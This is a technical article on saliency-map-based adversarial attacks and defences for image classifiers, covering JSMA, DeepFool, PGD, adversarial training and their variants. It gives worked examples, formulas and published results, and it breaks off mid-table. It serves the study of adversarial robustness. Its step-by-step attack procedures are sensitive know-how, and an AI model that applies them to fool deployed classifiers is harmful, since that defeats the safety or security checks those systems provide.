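# Saliency-map-based attacks and defences that move inputs across or away from the decision boundary

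## Moving an input towards or away from a decision boundary

Saliency-map-based attacks change a machine-learning classifier's output by altering the parts of an input that influence it most. An attacker calculates how strongly changing each pixel of an image or each attribute of a file would affect the output, alters the most influential ones, and repeats the process until the predicted class changes. Defenders use the same process either to push an input deeper into its predicted class or to pull a suspect input out of a class that an attacker may have pushed it into. A classifier with three features is enough to show most of the geometry behind both uses.

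### Classifiers, margins and budgets

A classifier takes a list of numbers, called features, and returns one of a fixed set of classes. For a greyscale image, the features are pixel intensities, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. As Carlini and Wagner (2016) describe in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the network usually computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so the class with the highest logit also has the highest probability, and the network returns that class.

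The margin is the predicted class's score minus the runner-up's. If three classes have logits of 3.1, 2.7 and −1.0, the margin is 0.4. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the margin is zero, so the top two classes tie and a small step can change the predicted class. With two classes, the boundary is typically a surface with one dimension fewer than the input space, and with more classes it is the union of the surfaces between each pair of class regions, as *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) explains.

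An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly, on purpose, so that the classifier gets it wrong. In an untargeted attack any wrong class will do, while in a targeted attack the attacker picks the class in advance. "Slightly" needs a measure, and the literature mostly uses three:

- L0 counts the features that change, by any amount.
- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change.
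- L-infinity is the largest change to any single feature, however many features change.

A perturbation budget is a cap on one of these numbers. Which number to cap depends on the data. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that L0 suits yes-or-no features better than L-infinity does. They concede that such budgets match real threats poorly, but argue that a model that fails within a small, well-defined budget will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too.

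### The saliency map as a derivative

Saliency maps were first used to interpret image classifiers. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts with a linear score, a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, in which the magnitude of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates its class score near any given image. The weights of that function are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels, and one backward pass computes them all. For colour images, the paper uses the largest magnitude across each pixel's colour channels.

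Simonyan and colleagues used saliency maps to see where in a photograph the evidence for a class lay. They fed the maps to a segmentation tool and located objects in the 2013 ImageNet challenge with a 46.4% error rate, against 29.9% for the winner, although they had not trained their network on object positions. They also noted that the derivative marks the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) used this idea to build an attack in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. They computed the full Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every class output with respect to every feature. Their Jacobian-based saliency map attack, or JSMA, uses it to change a few high-scoring features at a time until the network gives a chosen class. Although a picture of a saliency map can omit the signs of the derivatives, an attack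 needs them to determine whether to raise or lower each feature.

### A worked example with three features

Take a classifier with features a, b and c, each between 0 and 1, and a single score:

score = 2a − b + 0.5c − 0.6

The sign of the score determines the class, so the score serves as the margin. At (a, b, c) = (0.6, 0.4, 0.4), the score is 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.6 = 0.4. The saliency map consists of the score's derivatives with respect to a, b and c, which are 2, −1 and 0.5. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to lower the score by 0.4.

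The smallest change that moves an input to the boundary depends on how the change is measured. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the formulas. Under L2, the shortest path is perpendicular to the boundary, in the direction opposite to the weight vector. Its length is the score divided by the Euclidean length of the weight vector, here 0.4 / √(4 + 1 + 0.25), or about 0.175. Under L-infinity, only the largest change to any feature counts, so every feature should move by the same amount in the direction that lowers the score. That amount is the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights, 0.4 / 3.5, or about 0.114. If only a may change, it has to fall by 0.4 / 2 = 0.2.

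| Budget | Change to (a, b, c) | Size | Score after the step | Score with the signs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | (−0.152, +0.076, −0.038) | 0.175 | 0 | 0.8 |
| L-infinity | (−0.114, +0.114, −0.114) | 0.114 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Only a may change | (−0.2, 0, 0) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

Feature a is the obvious choice for a one-feature attack. Reaching the boundary by changing b alone would take a rise of 0.4, and changing c alone cannot reach it, since the score is still 0.2 at c = 0. Each step in the table lands exactly on the boundary, where the classes tie, so a real attack goes a little further. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the total change by 1.02, which gives a score of −0.008 here.

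The last column shows the defender's version, which flips the sign of each step. Adding 0.2 to a raises the score from 0.4 to 0.8, and the other two steps have the same effect. The distance to the boundary doubles under every measure, so a later attacker must make twice the change. This helps only if the input starts on the correct side of the boundary. If an attacker has already moved it across, the same step strengthens the wrong answer.

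The attack appears to need large changes to the input because the example has only three features. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* why images are much easier to attack. Under an L-infinity budget, the score can move by the budget times the average weight times the number of features. A small 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 features. With the same average weight as in the example, changing each feature by about 0.0001 would shift the score by 0.4. That change is far smaller than the 1/255 between neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

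### Why the map goes stale

A linear function has the same saliency map everywhere, so the map only needs to be calculated once. Most networks are linear only within regions of the input space. Many use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) proved that along any line through the input space of such a network, the gradient is constant within each linear piece but can jump where two pieces meet. Its toy example takes a person's age and income and returns a loan-approval score and a premium. For a 20-year-old earning $30,000, both derivatives of the approval score are zero, so someone relying on the saliency map at that point would conclude that neither feature mattered. On the line from there towards age 30 and $50,000, the derivatives jump to −1.7 for age and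 1 for income a little past age 23.

Smooth networks have a milder form of the same problem. Papernot and colleagues trained a tiny network to compute the logical AND of two inputs. Its output rose from 0.11 at (1, 0.37) to 0.95 at (1, 0.43), but the derivative near (1, 0) was close to zero. Flat regions like this hinder single-step methods. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* reports that vanishing gradients far from the boundary made one such method much less effective at locating it.

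The remedy is to recompute the derivatives after each step. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current input, moves to where that linear function would cross zero, and repeats until the class changes. On a digit classifier, its average change was a fifth the size of the fast gradient sign method's, which shifts every feature once by a fixed amount. Part of that gap arises because the comparison measured changes in the L2 norm, while the fast gradient sign method is designed for L-infinity. DeepFool also does not guarantee the smallest possible change.

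How far a single step lands from the decision boundary depends on the function's curvature. *The Signed Geometry of One-Shot Recourse* (2026) uses curvature to bound the remaining distance to the nearest boundary, but it makes the strong assumption that the gradient stays away from zero along some path to the boundary. Iterative methods also waste some computation by recomputing everything at each step. According to *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025), gradients change little after the first few iterations, so computation can be saved in the later steps.

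### The choices behind every procedure

Anyone who sets up such a loop, for attack or defence, has to choose which output to differentiate, which features to change, in which direction and by how much, and when to stop.

Results can depend on whether the output is a raw score (logit) or a probability. Simonyan and colleagues used raw scores when generating images typical of a class, because a class's probability can rise merely through the other classes' scores falling. Probabilities can also become almost insensitive to changes in the input. If the 0.4 in the example is the gap between two logits, the predicted class has a probability p of about 0.60, and the derivative of p is p(1 − p), or 0.24, times that of the gap. Multiplying every logit by 100 changes no predictions, but it reduces p(1 − p) to around 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, which ordinary computer arithmetic can round to zero. In *Reliable Evaluation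 of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) describe this problem in a published defence. The gradient of the usual training loss, which depends on the probabilities, was zero for almost every pixel, so a standard attack failed and the model looked much more robust than it was until they divided the logits by a constant.

The number of features that change depends largely on the norm used to limit the perturbation. An L0 limit restricts changes to a few features, while attacks under an L2 or L-infinity limit usually change all of them. The step size can be fixed or, as in DeepFool, set to the estimated distance to the boundary. With two classes, moving an input out of one class moves it into the other. When there are more than two classes, lowering the current class's score and raising a chosen class's score are different aims and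 produce different saliency maps.

Attackers can decide when to stop more easily than defenders, because they can stop when the label flips or the budget runs out. A defender who is strengthening a prediction has no label flip to watch for, so they must set the number or size of the steps beforehand.

### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The most widely used loop of this kind is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write its L-infinity form as

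next x = Π( x + α · sign(∇L) )

Here L is the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and α is the step size. Π is the projection, which moves any feature outside the budget to the nearest allowed value.

In the three-feature example, with a budget of 0.12 and steps of 0.05, each full step lowers the score by 0.05 × 3.5 = 0.175, so the score goes from 0.4 to 0.225 and then to 0.05. The third step would move each feature 0.15 from its start, but the projection cuts that back to 0.12, and the score ends at −0.02, just across the boundary. With a budget of 0.1, the score could not fall below 0.05, so no attack would succeed.

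On a real network, nobody can be sure that PGD has found the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that other attacks relying only on gradients would not do much better, though they allowed that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

Mądry and colleagues also used PGD for defence, through adversarial training, which looks for the weights that minimise the average loss under the worst attack the budget allows. The trainer attacks each batch of training examples, then updates the weights on the attacked versions with their correct labels. An earlier form by Goodfellow and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method and cut one network's error on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. PGD is a stronger attack to train against, and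 Mądry and colleagues' networks kept an accuracy of more than 89% on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, under the strongest attacks they tried. The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists adversarial training among the three classes of defence that have proven resilient, but notes that it takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs.

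### What the attacker can see, and how to score a defence

Everything so far assumes that the attacker can compute derivatives, which requires the model's weights. Most authors call this a white-box attack. NIST's definition also requires knowledge of the training data, which saliency maps do not need. A white-box attacker also knows about any defence in place and designs the attack to get past it.

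An attacker who sees only scores or probabilities can estimate the map by changing one feature at a time and measuring how the output changes. In the example, raising a by 0.01 raises the score by 0.02, so the derivative must be 2. This takes an extra query per feature, which is quick for three features but slow for 3,072, so designers of practical score-based attacks look for ways to use fewer queries.

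An attacker who sees only the winning label can still find the boundary by repeatedly halving the gap between a value that flips the class and one that doesn't. Setting a to 0 flips the class, as does 0.3, but 0.45 does not, and further halving closes in on 0.4, the crossing point from the table. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which similarly starts from a large change that fools the model and shrinks it while keeping the answer wrong. In a transfer attack, the attacker skips most of the queries by computing a white-box attack on a substitute model and trying the result on the real one.

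Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attack within a stated budget. A measured value is an upper limit, because a better attack may lower it. AutoAttack, the usual test, is Croce and Hein's fixed set of four attacks (two self-adjusting versions of PGD, another white-box attack and a score-based one) and needs no manual tuning. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained models from 2018 to 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 model it lists has 93.6% accuracy on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack with an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

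## Running the Jacobian-based saliency map attack step by step

Papernot and colleagues published JSMA in November 2015, when attacks on neural networks mostly followed the gradient of the training loss, which combines every class output into one number. JSMA differentiates the class outputs separately, so an attacker can choose a wrong class and look for pixels that raise its score while lowering the others. *ARMOR* (2026) still uses JSMA, with its original rule for choosing pixels, as one of several attacks it combines against a classifier that labels images as real or fake.

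Ideally, the attacker would find the smallest change that makes the network return the target class. Deep networks are too irregular for anyone to solve that problem directly, so JSMA changes the input greedily, two pixels at a time, and recalculates the saliency map after each step.

### Computing the Jacobian

For a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels and ten possible digits, the Jacobian holds 784 × 10, or 7,840, derivatives. Papernot and colleagues computed them from the input forwards, one layer at a time. If H is a layer's output, W its weights, b its constants and f its activation function, the chain rule gives, for each pixel x,

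∂H(this layer)/∂x = f′( W · H(previous layer) + b ) × ( W · ∂H(previous layer)/∂x )

The first layer's derivatives follow directly from its weights, and each later layer reuses those of the layer before. The more familiar backward pass gives the same numbers. It is also cheaper here, because the saliency map needs only two numbers for each pixel:

- T, the derivative of the target class's score
- O, the sum of the derivatives of all the other classes' scores

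One backward pass gives T for every pixel and a second gives O.

### The two saliency maps

Papernot and colleagues defined one map for raising pixel values and another for lowering them. On the map for raising values, a pixel scores zero if brightening it would lower the target's score (T is negative) or raise the other classes' combined score (O is positive). Otherwise, its score is T × |O|.

Darkening a pixel reverses its effects, so the map for lowering pixels reverses both conditions. A pixel scores zero if T is positive or O is negative, and |T| × O otherwise. The possible combinations of signs look like this, with invented numbers:

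| T (target class) | O (all other classes) | Score for raising the pixel | Score for lowering the pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| −3 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −3 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

A pixel that pushes the target and the other classes in the same direction scores zero on both maps. Multiplying T by |O| also favours pixels that affect both the target and the other classes over pixels that mainly affect one. A pixel with T = 10 and O = −0.1 scores only 1, while one with T = 2 and O = −2 scores 4.

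The attack must check both that a change raises the target class's logit and that it lowers the sum of the other logits, because Papernot and colleagues differentiated the logits, which can all rise together. If they had differentiated the probabilities, which sum to one, the first condition would guarantee the second.

The weak point is O, which gives every other class the same weight, however unlikely that class is. Carlini and Wagner give the example of a pixel that would raise the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's by 15. JSMA would not change that pixel, although the least likely class has almost no chance of becoming the prediction. JSMA can also favour a pixel that sets the attack back. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the target's logit by 3 and its strongest rival's by 4, while the logits of the eight remaining classes fall by 1 each. Then O is −4 and the pixel scores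 12, even though changing it leaves the target further behind its strongest rival.

### The loop and its settings

The attack starts with a correctly classified image, a target class and a search set containing all the pixels. It then repeats these steps:

1. Compute the Jacobian at the current image.
2. Score every pair of pixels in the search set.
3. Change both pixels of the best pair by the step size, θ.
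4. Remove either pixel from the search set if it has reached 0 or 1.
5. Run the network on the new image. Stop if it returns the target class, if the attack has used all its steps or if the search set is empty.

For the main experiment, Papernot and colleagues set θ to +1. Since pixel values run from 0 to 1, every chosen pixel goes straight to full white and leaves the search set. They had also tried smaller and negative values, but these increased the number of pixels the attack had to change. With θ at 0.25, for example, the attack could choose the same black pixel up to four times before it left the search set.

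A full step from black to white, however, may move the image well beyond the region where the derivatives are accurate. The attack computes the next Jacobian at the modified image, but it never undoes a step. A pixel that contributed little stays white and still counts towards the total. The set of changed pixels is therefore not always the smallest possible, and Carlini and Wagner later found smaller sets with a different method.

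The published pseudocode also includes pixels that are already white in the initial search set. These cannot get brighter, so an implementation should remove them before the first step.

The distortion limit, Υ, is the largest percentage of pixels that the attacker may change. Each step changes two pixels, so for a 784-pixel image

maximum number of steps = ⌊ 784 × Υ / (2 × 100) ⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. Papernot and colleagues used a limit of 14.5%. That gives 784 × 14.5 / 200 = 56.84, which rounds down to 56 steps. In 56 steps the attack can change 112 pixels, or 14.29% of the image, so the effective limit is slightly below the nominal one.

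### Why the attack searches for pairs

Few single pixels meet both conditions at once. In a pair, one pixel can make up for a small fault in the other, because the attack adds up their derivatives before checking the signs. Papernot and colleagues illustrate this with two pixels:

| | T | O | Score for raising |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel | 5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Second pixel | −0.5 | −6 | 0 |
| Both together | 4.5 | −5.9 | 26.55 |

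Neither pixel qualifies on its own, because brightening the first would slightly raise the other classes and brightening the second would slightly lower the target. Brightening both raises the target by 4.5 and lowers the others by 5.9 for each unit of change, so the pair's score is 4.5 × 5.9 = 26.55.

Descriptions of JSMA often leave out that the attack selects features in pairs. In *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018) give the formula for single features and mention only in a footnote that both the original paper and their widely shared code use pairs. Implementing the formula as printed produces a weaker attack.

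Searching for the best pair of pixels means scoring many combinations. A 784-pixel image has 784 × 783 / 2 = 306,936 pairs, and a full run of 56 steps scores about 15 million, even though the search set shrinks by two pixels after each step. Searching groups of three might turn up still better combinations, but there are about 80 million to score at the first step alone.

Searching all pairs of features is manageable for small digit images, and Papernot and colleagues generated each adversarial image in under a second. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, however, has 268,203 features and about 36 billion pairs. Carlini and Wagner judged that the search required too much computation to run on ImageNet photographs of that size. When they dropped the pair search, the attack's success rate fell sharply, and they recorded JSMA as failing on every image.

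### Results on handwritten digits

Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their network was a version of LeNet, an early design for reading digits. It had two convolutional layers, which detect small local patterns, each followed by a layer that shrinks the result, then a layer of 500 units and a ten-class output. After training on MNIST's training images, it classified 99.41% of the test images correctly.

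The first test used ten images, one of each digit, and set no limit on distortion. The attack succeeded for all 90 combinations of source and target digit, whether it raised or lowered pixel values.

They also ran the attack on a blank image. For the targets 0, 2, 3 and 5, the result was recognisably the target digit, which they took as a sign that the maps pick out pixels relevant to each class. Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with stronger attacks on their own network and could not recognise any of the digits. A network can evidently classify an image as a digit even if the image lacks the strokes a person would look for.

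For the main experiment, Papernot and colleagues took 10,000 images each from the training, validation and test sets and aimed every image at all nine wrong digits. Each of the 270,000 attacks used θ = +1 and could change at most 14.5% of the pixels. The network returned the target class in 97.10% of them. Successful attacks changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 pixels in 16 steps. With failed attacks included, the average was 4.44%. Success rates for the three sets were between 97.05% and 97.19%, so success did not depend on whether the network had seen an image during training.

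Papernot and colleagues chose the 14.5% limit after trying different values and finding that the success rate barely rose beyond it. The 97.10% success rate applies to that limit. A stricter limit would have lowered it, so it is a poor guide to what an attacker could do by changing only 10 or 20 pixels.

Lowering pixel values worked much less well, succeeding in 64.7% of 9,000 attacks with the second map. Papernot and colleagues suggest that removing bright pixels removes information that the network needs to recognise any digit, including the target. A simpler reason may also be that the attack has far fewer pixels to change, since most of an MNIST image is black background and cannot get darker.

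| | Raising pixels | Lowering pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks | 270,000 | 9,000 |
| Success rate | 97.10% | 64.7% |
| Average share of pixels changed in successful attacks | 4.02% | 3.62% |

The average change in the right-hand column leaves out failed attacks, and more than a third of the attacks that lowered pixels failed. If the failures were mostly the difficult cases, leaving them out would by itself lower the average, so the smaller changes don't show that lowering pixels is more efficient.

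Carlini and Wagner later ran JSMA on 1,000 MNIST test images. With randomly chosen targets it always succeeded, but it changed 56 pixels on average, rather than the 32 reported by Papernot and colleagues. Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful however many pixels it changed, so their average includes cases that would have exceeded a 112-pixel limit. They also used a different network, and Papernot and colleagues' figures all come from a single trained model. Burkard and Lagesse (2019), in *Can Intelligent Hyperparameter Selection Improve Resistance to Adversarial Examples?*, criticise testing attacks on only one model and find that the settings used to build and train a network affect its resistance.

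### Whether people could still read the digits

An adversarial image is of little use if people also read it as the target digit. Papernot and colleagues recruited 349 participants through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They showed them original and altered images and asked whether each was a digit and, if so, which one.

| Images | Judged to be a digit | Digit named correctly |
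|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97.4% | 95.3% |
| Altered, up to 14.29% of pixels | 95% | 90% |
| Altered, more than 14.29% of pixels | – | 71% |

The 14.29% threshold corresponds to 112 pixels, the most the attack could change in the main experiment. Most successful attacks changed far fewer, so people would usually have read the images correctly. Some later accounts exaggerate the effect of crossing the threshold. For example, *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (Pauling, Gimson and colleagues, 2022) describes images above it as unrecognisable, although participants still named 71% of them correctly.

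A separate test varied the step size. When pixels moved by no more than 0.7 in either direction, participants named the digits about as accurately as they named the originals. With full steps of +1 or −1, accuracy fell to about 90%. Smaller steps keep the digit easier to read but require the attacker to change more pixels.

Papernot and colleagues' evidence doesn't fully support their conclusion that people could not perceive the alterations, because they asked participants to name the digit, not to say whether the image had been altered. A digit covered in white specks can be readable and still look odd. Simple arithmetic could detect the changes, since the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels was always higher in the adversarial images than in the originals. Papernot and colleagues mentioned this as a possible detection method, but saw no reason to assume that it would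 work reliably elsewhere.

### Measuring which digits resist attack

The failure rate, 2.9% overall, varied by digit. Images of 0, 2 and 8 were hard to turn into other digits, while images of 1, 7 and 9 were easy. As targets, 1 and 7 were the hardest and 0, 8 and 9 the easiest. This may be partly because an attack that only brightens pixels can add strokes but not erase them, and a 1 or a 7 has few strokes.

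Papernot and colleagues also tracked the class probabilities during the attacks. When a combination of original and target class was difficult, most of the extra changes were needed to move the image out of its original class. After that, reaching the target took a similar number of changes for every combination. They linked this to the network being more confident about some digits than others.

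The number of pixels JSMA changes can vary widely with the target class, even for a single image. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, it changed 20 pixels on average to reach each image's easiest target and 180 to reach the hardest. Those 180 pixels are nearly a quarter of the image, well over the limit that Papernot and colleagues had set.

Neither the success rate nor the average distortion describes this difficulty well alone. A strict limit produces many failures with small changes, and a loose one produces few failures with larger changes. Papernot and colleagues combined the two in a measure called hardness. For a source digit s and a target digit t, they ran the attack at several limits and recorded the success rate τ and average distortion ε at each. Hardness is the area under the curve of distortion against success rate, which they approximated as

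H(s, t) ≈ Σ (τₖ₊₁ − τₖ) × (εₖ₊₁ + εₖ) / 2

Suppose three limits give success rates of 20%, 60% and 100%, with average distortions of 1%, 2% and 4%. The hardness is then 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8. If the distortions were twice as large at the same success rates, the hardness would be 3.6.

The experiment used nine limits on the share of pixels changed, from 0.3%, which allows one step, to 38.3%, which allows 150. Each limit was tested with 9,000 attacks, an average of 100 for each source-target pair. The resulting table of hardness values looked much like the table of average distortions, but it drew on all nine limits instead of one.

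The formula can underrate very resistant combinations because it only adds up area over the success rates that the attack reaches. If an attack never succeeded more than 10% of the time, with average distortions of up to 10%, the hardness could not exceed 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the combination would appear easier than the one in the example. Such cases are unlikely on MNIST, where nearly every attack succeeds under the loosest limits, but the problem could be serious on a better-defended network.

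### Predicting resistance with adversarial distance

Hardness is only known after thousands of attacks, and it describes pairs of classes. A defender would rather know in advance whether a particular input is vulnerable. Papernot and colleagues tried several complicated estimators, including some based on second derivatives, and settled on a simple count from the first saliency map:

A(X, t) = 1 − (number of features with a positive score) / (total number of features)

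The adversarial distance from input X to target t is 1 minus the fraction of pixels with positive saliency scores. If 196 of 784 pixels have positive scores, the distance is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. A value near 1 means the attacker has few useful pixels to start from, so the attack should be difficult. The experiment used pairs of pixels instead of single ones, to match the attack.

To test the measure, they calculated the adversarial distance for 1,000 images, averaged it for each combination of source and target, and compared the averages with the table of hardness values. The patterns looked alike, and they considered the measure accurate enough for their purposes. However, they gave no correlation coefficient and did not check whether images with a larger adversarial distance needed more changes than other images of the same digit. They wanted to use the measure to rank individual images, but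 the averages could match well even if it were useless for that.

The formula for adversarial distance also has two limitations. It counts useful pixels without weighting them by how useful they are, so multiplying every derivative by ten leaves the distance unchanged. It also leaves out the margin, so in a linear classifier like the three-feature example, the adversarial distance to a given target is the same for an input beside the decision boundary as for one far from it. A deep network's map varies between images, but a defender still can't tell from the count how far behind the target class is.

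Papernot and colleagues proposed measuring a whole network's robustness by the smallest adversarial distance over a large set of inputs and targets. They also trained a new network with 18,000 adversarial images added to the training set. When they ran the attack again on this network, the success rate fell by 7.2% and the average distortion rose by 37.5%. But they reported no robustness value for either network, so it is unknown whether the measure would have reflected the improvement.

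Later work tested predictions on individual inputs and found the margin to be a useful starting point. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) examined 32 adversarially trained image classifiers in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*. For each of 10,000 test images, they compared the margin between the top two logits with the L-infinity distance to the decision boundary, which they estimated using an attack that looks for the smallest successful change. They calculated Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put all the images in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

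The correlation was between 0.68 and 0.85 for 30 of the models. Leaving ties aside, a correlation of 0.68 means that the margin correctly identifies which of two images is closer to the boundary 84% of the time. The other two models had correlations of 0.28 and 0.43. To catch 95% of the images that were vulnerable within a budget of 8/255, a defender using the margin would wrongly flag between 12% and 33% of the resistant images on the first 30 models, but more than 82% on the other two. A model's robust accuracy did not predict which group it fell into, so a defender has to measure the correlation before relying on the margin.

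These results do not carry over directly to the network that Papernot and colleagues attacked, which had no adversarial training. Almost every image is close to the boundary on such a network, so there is little difference in distance to rank. Ngnawé and colleagues also left open how the margin behaves on inputs designed to make it misleading.

In *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, Xu, Wang and Lu (2026) studied attacks that make a detector miss pedestrians in street scenes. They estimated the clean image's distance to the boundary from the detector's margin, the length of the margin's gradient and the curvature in the steepest direction. Without curvature, the estimate is the margin divided by the gradient's length, the same calculation that gave 0.175 in the three-feature example. The estimate predicted the number of steps an attack needed much better for PGD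 (rank correlation 0.92 to 0.98) than for a second attack, which targets the detector's confidence that an object is present (0.61 to 0.70).

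## Choosing between the original attack, its variants and newer sparse attacks

Anyone who downloads an implementation of JSMA should first check whether it differentiates probabilities or logits. In one set of tests on handwritten digits, the probability version changed 18 pixels on average, while the logit version changed 52. On networks with defensive distillation, a once-popular defence, the probability version almost always failed and the logit version always succeeded. Later attacks replace JSMA's greedy search with other methods.

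### Logits or probabilities

When JSMA differentiates probabilities, one of its two conditions becomes redundant. The probabilities F sum to one at every input, so their derivatives with respect to any pixel x sum to zero:

Σ ∂F/∂x = 0, and therefore O = −T

As before, T is the target's derivative and O is the sum of all the other classes' derivatives. If T is positive, O must be negative and the score T × |O| equals T², so the map ranks pixels by how quickly they raise the target's probability.

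The pair search also becomes unnecessary. A pair's score is the square of the sum of its two T values, so the best pair is always the two pixels with the highest T. On a 784-pixel image, sorting 784 T values finds the same pair as scoring all 306,936 pairs.

Logits have no fixed sum, so O carries separate information, but it treats every rival class alike. Softmax weights them. If Z stands for the logits and t for the target class, the chain rule gives

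∂Fₜ/∂x = Fₜ × [ (1 − Fₜ) × ∂Zₜ/∂x − Σ Fₖ × ∂Zₖ/∂x ]

where the sum runs over the other classes k. Each rival's logit counts in proportion to its probability. Take the earlier example of a pixel that raises the target's logit by 3 and its strongest rival's by 4 while lowering the other eight by 1 each. The logit version gives it a score of 12. Suppose the target has a probability of 0.10, the rival 0.88 and the other eight classes 0.02 between them. The bracket is then 0.9 × 3 − 0.88 × 4 + 0.02 × 1 = −0.8, so the probability version rejects the pixel.

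In the probability version, the factor Fₜ in front of the bracket is close to zero when the network is very sure of another class, so every derivative can round to zero. Papernot and colleagues chose logits because softmax produced extreme derivatives, which made their saliency maps less accurate.

Published accounts disagree about whether the original attack used logits or probabilities. Papernot and colleagues wrote their formulas for probabilities but later explained that their code differentiated the last hidden layer, whose ten outputs are the logits. A survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2017), correctly describes the original as using logits but credits Carlini and Wagner with the probability version. Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, credit Carlini and Wagner with the logit version instead. Another survey, *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of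 Deep Neural Networks* (2018), mixes the two versions by using a Jacobian of logits but describing its entries as effects on a probability.

Carlini and Wagner named the two versions JSMA-Z, which uses logits, and JSMA-F, which uses probabilities, but they invented neither. They confirmed with the original team that it had switched to probabilities when it tested defensive distillation.

Measurements don't settle which is better:

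| Test | Features changed, probabilities | Features changed, logits |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, MNIST, easiest target | 17 | 20 |
| Carlini and Wagner, MNIST, random target | 45 | 56 |
| Carlini and Wagner, CIFAR-10, easiest target | 25 | 20 |
| Carlini and Wagner, CIFAR-10, random target | 110 | 58 |
| Wiyatno and Xu, MNIST, easiest target | 17.9 | 52.0 |
| Wiyatno and Xu, CIFAR-10, easiest target | 15.5 | 42.2 |

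For the easiest MNIST target, the two teams' results are close for the probability version but differ by a factor of 2.6 for the logit version, so the network or the code must have a large effect. Running both versions and keeping the smaller change for each image takes little compute and removes the need to choose between them.

### Letting the attack choose the target and direction

The original attack needs a target class and a choice between raising and lowering pixel values. Wiyatno and Xu removed both requirements. Their non-targeted version lowers the true class's score instead of raising a target's, which only requires swapping the two saliency maps. It stops when the model predicts any wrong class.

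At each step, their maximal version scores every pair of pixels for every class, including the true one, and for both brightening and darkening. It then makes the highest-scoring change, which may push the input towards a wrong class or away from the true one. It keeps a record of past changes so that it doesn't get stuck in a loop of making and reversing them.

In the tests behind the last two rows of the table, the maximal attack on probabilities changed 14.1 pixels on MNIST, compared with 17.9 for the original. It changed more pixels than the original on CIFAR-10 (19.1 against 15.5) and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures (18.8 against 17.5). The original had an advantage in these tests because Wiyatno and Xu ran it against every wrong class and kept the easiest. The maximal attack needed only one run, although each of its steps takes more computation.

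Wiyatno and Xu also tried cutting the step from 1 to 0.1 and limiting each pixel's change to 0.5. The maximal attack on MNIST then changed 31.5 pixels instead of 14.9, but the Euclidean length of the change fell from 3.04 to 1.71.

### Weighted and Taylor saliency maps

Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, kept the logits but borrowed softmax's weights. Their weighted JSMA replaces O with

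W = Σ Fₖ × ∂Zₖ/∂x, summed over all classes except the target

A pixel scores T × |W| if T is positive and W is negative, and zero otherwise. Suppose the current class has a probability of 0.5, the target 0.49, a third class 0.01 and the rest zero. The weighted map gives the current class 50 times the weight of the third class and gives the rest no weight, because their probabilities cannot fall further.

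T and W are the two parts of the bracket in the softmax formula, apart from the factor 1 − Fₜ, so when both conditions hold, a small increase in the pixel must raise the target's probability. The original conditions don't guarantee this.

Taylor JSMA also takes account of how far a pixel can still move. It multiplies both T and W by 1 − x, so a single pixel's score becomes

(1 − x)² × T × |W|

A pixel at 0.9 keeps a hundredth of its weighted score, and a white pixel scores zero. For pairs, both attacks add the two pixels' contributions before multiplying, as the original attack does.

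On MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images, with at most 56 steps of two features each, Combey and colleagues measured:

| | Original | Weighted | Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, success rate | 87.34% | 96.98% | 98.68% |
| MNIST, features changed | 44.63 | 38.10 | 35.50 |
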